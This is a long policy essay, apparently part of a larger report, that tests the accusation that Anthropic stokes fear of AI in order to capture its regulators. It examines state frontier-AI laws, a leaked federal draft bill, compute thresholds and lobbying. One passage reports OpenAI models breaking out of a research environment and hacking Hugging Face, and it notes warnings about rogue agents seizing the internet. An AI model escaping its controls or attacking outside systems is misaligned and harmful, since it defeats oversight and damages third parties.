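Critics of the company are better witnesses. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator who thinks Anthropic does great harm, agrees that its employees are genuinely worried. So does Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September 2026. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported his statement that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. An employee who left in disgust and thought the fear was a sales pitch would have had good reason to say so. Sacks suggested that the resignation was staged, which would make Coxon's testimony worthless, but there is little evidence that it was.

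Clark's essay is strange enough to be evidence against Sacks's charge. A lobbyist who wanted a disclosure bill would have written about disclosure, but Clark wrote about creatures in a dark bedroom, said he was "deeply afraid", and gave Sacks an easy target. Axios judged at the time that Anthropic's work on regulation would not help it "gain traction in Trump's D.C.", though it might help the company recruit researchers who care about safety. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* added that many critics of the industry consider such talk self-serving because it makes the companies seem more valuable and powerful. So the essay might have helped with hiring and fundraising even though it was useless for lobbying. Those motives are a weaker explanation for the boat experiment, which Clark and Amodei wrote about in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded.

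The evidence from around Anthropic's share sale is mixed. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown in AI development. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing". A slowdown is an odd thing for a fast-growing company to recommend when it is about to sell shares. But Anthropic made the slowdown conditional on its global peers agreeing and on some means of enforcement, so it might never have to slow down.

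Amodei has also softened his warning about white-collar jobs, and now describes AI as a multiplier of output. Ma (2026) observed in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Sam Altman changed his message in a similar way while their companies were preparing to sell shares. This suggests that business affects what the two men say in public. Yet Amodei made his warnings about rogue AI more alarming in September, two months before the sale. Overall, the evidence favors the view that he and Clark believe what they say about the largest risks, even if they choose when to say it.

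### Building what it fears

If they do believe it, they face another complaint. Axios asked whether Anthropic was being hypocritical by expressing "appropriate fear" while raising and spending billions to advance AI. Shapira accuses the company of "tractability washing", meaning that it makes the safety problem look manageable and so makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI. Rob Miles, a YouTuber who debated Shapira, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on the problem, but he too said it would be better if nobody were moving toward superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, thought the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

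Anthropic's usual defense is that others would build the technology anyway, and that it is better to have a worried company among the leaders. Even if that defense fails, the complaint of hypocrisy supports Sacks's charge less than it seems to, because Shapira thinks the danger is real and Anthropic is making it worse, while Sacks thinks Anthropic is exaggerating it. If Shapira is right, Anthropic's warnings are justified, and the company should be even more frightened than it is.

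The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risks, organized the broadest attack of this kind on November 18, 2026. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", and that it has used "safety branding" while quietly weakening its safety pledges. According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the organizers cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic went public on November 19 and raised more than $81 billion. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the statement had over 1,000 signatories by November 24.

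Anthropic's abandoned commitment is better evidence of its motives than its racing, since every company at the frontier is racing. Anthropic had promised to stop under certain conditions even if its competitors did not, and it took the promise back. A skeptic will say that its ambition overcame its fear. Amodei could reply that a company that stops alone hands the lead to someone else, which is why he now asks for a joint slowdown. Neither explanation requires him to have lied about the danger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, finds it "frustrating" because it sometimes makes substantial sacrifices to do admirable things and at other times disappoints him deeply. He thinks it can be the best of the available companies and still not be good enough (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

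The signatories also accuse Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", a charge very close to Sacks's. But they name no law, and they would probably disagree about which law was self-serving. They include Nate Soares, whose institute wants to stop the development of superintelligence; Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI to advance faster; and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models. The list shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but it is not evidence about the company's lobbying.

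Sacks has blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The Center for AI Safety must be near the middle of any such complex, yet it attacked Anthropic on the eve of the largest share sale in history. The attack counts against this part of Sacks's account. Safety groups may share donors and worries with the company, but at least some of them are not working for it.

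### Sincere capture

Anthropic could be sincere and still capture its regulators. Many different rules might reduce the risk of an AI disaster, including disclosure, licensing, strict liability and a ban on training larger models. Anthropic's policy staff naturally know most about rules that resemble what the company already does. Those rules also cost it least, and the staff may honestly think they are the best ones. If legislators who know less about AI take their advice, the law will favor Anthropic even though nobody has lied or conspired.

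Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, distracts from existing harms such as the use of AI in war. ABC News, which published the AP story, also mentioned surveillance and the environmental effects of data centers. A company may sincerely worry about extinction and still find it more comfortable to discuss than its own electricity use.

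Amodei's financial stake is a good reason to read his proposals carefully. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, asks for "a modicum of skepticism" about his motives, which is fair. It also predicts that more regulation would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. That may be true, but it depends on what the rules say, and nobody can work it out from how rich Amodei is.

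### Whether the fears were unfounded

Fear-mongering means spreading alarm that the facts do not justify, so the accusation depends partly on whether the alarm is justified. One of Clark's testable claims in October 2025 was that AI systems may pursue goals their designers did not intend. Kahn reported that OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks, an expensive step that suggests the company considered the problem real.

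Clark also claimed in 2025 that AI had begun to help build its successors. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Anthropic benefits from a high number because it is about to sell shares. Even so, the true figure would have to be far lower for Clark's cautious claim to look exaggerated.

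Other warnings have less evidence behind them so far. Clark's remark that AI is "coming to life" is too vague to test, and the 26 percent figure does not show that any model has wishes of its own about its successor. In September 2026 Amodei warned that large groups of rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet, perhaps within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. Those six months are not over, and the Hugging Face incident fell far short of a takeover of the internet.

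Others in the AI industry share Anthropic's worries. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a call to moderate the speed of AI development. By July 28 it had 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google. Altman and other AI leaders said they supported the idea, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. Their support makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the fear to gain an advantage over OpenAI and Google, but all three companies could still gain at the expense of everyone else.

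When Sacks spoke of a "panic" in September 2026, he also suggested to CBS News that fears of AI harming people were overblown, and said developers were responsible for making their products safe. This is more defensible than calling the danger invented. People can panic about a real danger, and Sacks could accept everything in Kahn's report and still find talk of human extinction wildly out of proportion. Albergotti explained the outlook behind this in 2025. Sacks believed that AI was improving gradually in a competitive market and that predictions of doom and mass unemployment had failed. "Fear-mongering" is therefore a poor description of Clark's two testable claims, but a fairer one of Amodei's six-month warning, unless events prove him right.

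### Sacks's own interests

Sacks's critics have questioned his own motives. Axios asked whether it was hypocritical of him to complain of regulatory capture when he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology interests in Silicon Valley. 404 Media granted that AI companies may use fear to influence regulation, but said the argument would be more compelling from someone other than Sacks and Musk. In its view, they had found "a much better way" to help their companies and investments, by working for the president and bullying their competitors in public.

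Sacks has denied the charge of bullying. When Bloomberg suggested that his criticism had led to federal scrutiny of Anthropic, he wrote that "nothing could be further from the truth". His reply addresses his conduct in office but not his investments, some of which he kept while he served.

Sacks's interests are a reason to check what he says, just as Amodei's are, but they don't make it false. SB 53 costs a startup the same amount no matter who complains about it. The counter-charge does matter to the choice between their policies, because companies can profit from the absence of rules as well as from rules. An investor who helps keep his industry unregulated from inside the White House may also be serving that industry, even if he is right about Anthropic.

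## Who the laws bind and who was behind them

Whether a law hurts startups depends first on which companies it covers. Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The duties below come from the statute as reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

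| Subject | Any developer above 10^26 operations | Only those also above $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Publish basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Safety plan | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same |
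| Models used internally | No duty | Send the state a summary of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; tell staff their rights | Also run an anonymous reporting channel |
| Fines | None in the statute | Up to $1 million per violation |

Amodei therefore overstated the exemption in October 2025, when he wrote that the bill exempted any company with revenue below $500 million, and again in August 2026. *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also notes that all frontier developers must publish transparency reports. But the mistake makes little difference to most startups. A smaller developer can put the required facts in the documentation it already publishes, and it faces no fine if it forgets. The requirement also applies only to developers that have spent well over $100 million on computing,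 so the companies between the two cutoffs are those that have raised enormous sums and sell very little.

A startup that adapts someone else's model also seems to fall outside the laws. The definition of a frontier developer counts only the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use, so the operations used to train Kimi K2.5 would not count toward the total for a firm like Cursor.

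The threshold of 10^26 operations may even exclude much of what Anthropic sells. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than that. If so, SB 53 does not require a transparency report for them.

The two analyses that legislators received before the final votes estimate what SB 53 would cost the state, but not what it would cost startups or developers of any other size. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), written for the Assembly, estimates that the state's emergency office would spend perhaps the low millions of dollars a year. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) adds about $2 million a year for the state's Department of Justice. Sacks's claim of harm therefore rests on the general argument about fixed costs, which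 is weak for this law because the expensive duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, which opposed SB 53, made nearly the opposite complaint, that the bill now concentrated on large developers when a small company could build a dangerous model too. They gave the example of DeepSeek and quoted the governor's own expert group, which had warned against cutoffs based on company size. In September 2025 legislators had raised the bill's revenue cutoff from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million. Anthropic had supported the revenue exemption and proposed an early version of it, according to Amodei.

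Yandle's signs of a bootlegger were tougher standards for newcomers and exemptions for established firms. SB 53 has neither, and its duties grow with revenue. It could still help Anthropic against companies of its own size. In a letter of support that the California Legislature reprinted, Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalize what it already did and create "a level playing field", since developers might otherwise cut back on safety to compete. Anthropic would benefit from a rule that costs it almost nothing and makes a careless rival hire a safety team, much as eastern coal benefited from the scrubber rule. But Anthropic also wrote that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices, so its advantage over them would be slight.

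### Who brought about the state laws

Most of the "state regulatory frenzy" had nothing to do with frontier models. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted AI bills in all 50 states in 2025, and 38 states adopted around 100 measures in total, on subjects such as deepfakes, chatbots and the government's own use of AI. Anthropic's letter described SB 53 as the first law to govern frontier developers. Frontier safety therefore accounted for about one measure in a hundred when Sacks wrote his post, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. Sacks also singled out Colorado's discrimination law, but he has not shown that Anthropic had anything to do with it.

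Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, and appointed a group of experts to advise on an alternative. In June 2025 the group recommended more disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, which became the main parts of the bill. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses names three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. It lists 48 supporters in all, including labor unions, the University of California and many AI safety groups, and eight opponents, all business associations. The Assembly passed the final text 45 to 7 on September 12, four days after Anthropic endorsed it.

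Anthropic nevertheless did more than endorse SB 53. Amodei described the company's part in a post on X in December 2026, replying to a safety advocate who had questioned its record. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), on the news site 凤凰网, includes the full post in Chinese translation. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had produced a stronger draft before SB 53, that this draft became one of the inputs to the bill, and that Wiener then had to weaken it until at least one other large AI company would stay neutral. Sacks was therefore right to suspect that Wiener and Anthropic had worked together. But if Wiener had to make concessions to other companies, Anthropic's support was not enough to pass the bill it wanted.

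Anthropic has since announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of Newsom's expert group, will become its first chief global affairs officer. Sacks did not have this fact in 2025, but a suspicious reader could add it to his case. Taking the job later doesn't show that Cuéllar favored the company earlier, and his group advised against the kind of exemption that Anthropic wanted, but career moves like this do make people worry about capture.

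Anthropic's record on other bills is mixed. On SB 1047, Amodei says he spent weeks reading the bill, wrote several alternative versions, and drafted most of the company's letter proposing amendments. He tried and failed to soften the industry's opposition, then sent Newsom a cautious letter of support and called him before the veto. Amodei also says he read public choice economics, the field that developed around theories like Stigler's, to see whether talk of capture had merit. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that the way critics apply it to AI makes almost no sense.

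In June 2025 Clark criticized New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature had just passed, and warned that its fines for technical violations could endanger smaller companies. A company trying to impose costs on startups would be unlikely to object to those fines. Anthropic welcomed the law after Governor Kathy Hochul signed a revised version that December. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as The Paypers reported in November 2026.

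Sacks has a better case about what happened after his post. In 凤凰网's translation, Amodei wrote that the passage of SB 53 allowed Anthropic to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also claimed a key role in Illinois, whose law SB 315 he considers the strongest in the country. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster noted that month that it was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Amodei was writing to people who thought Anthropic had done too little, so he had a reason to exaggerate. Even allowing for that, Anthropic was clearly a leading force behind frontier safety laws in 2026. But it promoted these bills after the frenzy Sacks complained of in 2025, so they cannot have caused it.

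Anthropic's opponents had more money. Federal disclosures for 2025 show that Anthropic spent about $3 million on lobbying and Meta about $26 million, though Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, had by then raised about $125 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. These sums make it hard to picture Anthropic overwhelming the rest of the industry, though money is a crude measure of influence and a small company can win by persuading the right legislator.

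### Anthropic's draft bill

The federal bill that Politico published on October 16, 2026 is better evidence of what Anthropic wants, because the company wrote it. Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill represented proposals the company had been urging on federal and state lawmakers since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported at the time that those proposals would require independent testing of models trained with more than 10^25 operations and let the government block dangerous ones.

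In the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell Commerce. The government could then block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

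*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that Commerce would have to petition a federal court for the order. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, objected that the draft did not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

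The draft would also override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, while leaving laws on subjects such as child safety in place. Anthropic was therefore proposing to replace the state laws that Sacks had blamed it for with a single federal one. This is consistent with Amodei's position during the fight over the moratorium, when he accepted preemption if it came with a federal standard. It is hard to reconcile with the charge that Anthropic wanted to burden startups with many different state rules.

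### What 10^25 operations cost

Sacks objected mainly to the FLOP threshold. The day after the leak, he wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St. On November 30 he added that the threshold, 10^25 operations, is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 associated with leading models, and that richer laboratories could absorb the costs more easily (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

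A company would need roughly $14 million to $21 million to rent the chips for a training run that crosses that line. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100, and rents for $2 to $3 an hour. At that speed, 10^25 operations take 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours, so a company with 10,000 chips would finish in about a month. Reaching SB 53's threshold of 10^26 would cost between $140 million and $210 million, and reaching 10^27 would cost between $1.4 billion and $2.1 billion. These figures exclude salaries, data and failed experiments, which can cost more than the final run.

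So the startup with $20 million in revenue that pays its engineers and rents Claude could not reach the threshold in the draft, but a startup that raised a large round of investment could. Sacks's word "eventually" also matters, because the threshold is fixed and computing gets cheaper. If the price of an operation halved every two years, a run of 10^25 operations would cost $2 million to $3 million after six years, which many ordinary software companies could pay.

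His comparison with 10^27 is less convincing. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. That is less than ten times the draft's threshold, not a hundred times. If Anthropic had set the threshold at 10^27, as Sacks's comparison might suggest, most of its own new models would have been exempt, so a company trying to burden only its rivals would have had reason to do so. But Sacks could use Kaplan's figures to argue that if 10^26 operations are enough to build one of the best models, computing power is a poor way to tell the leaders from the companies chasing them, and a cutoff by revenue or capability would work better.

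Anthropic's June framework had such a cutoff. It covered only large developers above the 10^25 computing threshold, and one way to qualify as large was to have more than $500 million in AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The spokesperson's description of the draft implies that this test should carry over. If it did, Sacks's objection fails for nearly every startup, however cheap computing becomes. If the drafters left it out, he found a serious flaw that contradicts what Anthropic had promised in public. EconoTimes does not mention a revenue test in its account of his remarks.

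### Too weak and too strict

Sacks thought the draft would cover too many companies, but safety advocates thought it would do too little to the ones it covered. Hashim compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Like the draft, that bill would override state laws on frontier AI, but it would also set standards for evaluators and require them to be licensed. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules as AI improved. Hashim did think the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act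 on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research.

Together, the two complaints describe what a captured rule would look like. In Stigler's account, established firms want to carry on as before while newcomers pay to enter. A law would suit Anthropic very well if it let the company choose a friendly evaluator, made its models almost impossible to block, and made every ambitious startup pay for an audit.

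The text fits only half of this pattern. Its leniency would apply to everyone it covers, so a startup could hire the same undemanding evaluator and would have the same protection in court. If Bullock is right about the price of audits, they would cost the startup much less than Sacks fears and would be unlikely to keep it out of the market. The security requirements might cost more, and they would burden a small company more than a large one, but that is a narrower complaint than Sacks's.

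The draft protects Anthropic from the government. Hashim attributes this to the company's treatment by a "capricious executive branch", and the Pentagon's attempt to label it a supply chain risk makes that explanation plausible. Anthropic is still writing rules in its own interest, which is capture in the broad sense, though its rivals would get the same benefit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that a government facing an irreversible danger must be able to halt a model first and debate it afterward. Anthropic had compared its procedure to the one for urgent workplace dangers. He replies that those dangers are ordinary, and that even there a court can issue a temporary order without notice. He thinks AI makes a quick halt more necessary because the evaluator chosen by the company would probably be the government's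 only source of information from inside it.

Amodei answers this in his December post by arguing that agencies with unlimited discretion often approve things carelessly, whereas agencies that must justify themselves to a court do more rigorous work. A rule that sounds lenient may therefore turn out strict. He admits that this argument looks self-serving. It could be right about routine approvals, where an agency has time to prepare a case, but wrong about emergencies.

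Anthropic began to retreat within days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, called the preemption language "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it. He wanted to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. He defended the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion as taken from California law, but agreed that it was probably time to reconsider it. On blocking models, he said courts should apply a meaningful standard to guard against abuse, but not one so high that the government never used the power.

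In December Amodei went further and said he had not read the draft. 凤凰网 reports his explanation that congressional offices had asked to see Anthropic's framework in legislative form, and that his team had done this quickly, without meaning it as a complete bill. He wrote that if it had been a serious attempt to pass a law, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington. He took responsibility for the mistakes. The explanation is believable but unflattering, and it is hard to square with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on these policies. A chief executive who had planned to capture his industry's regulator with this bill would presumably have read it, but his lobbyists were still offering it to Congress.

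Amodei now says that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states may exceed. That would meet the advocates' objection to preemption, but any startup above the threshold would have to follow the federal rules plus whatever each state added. Both Sacks and Anthropic said in 2025 that they wanted to avoid such a patchwork.
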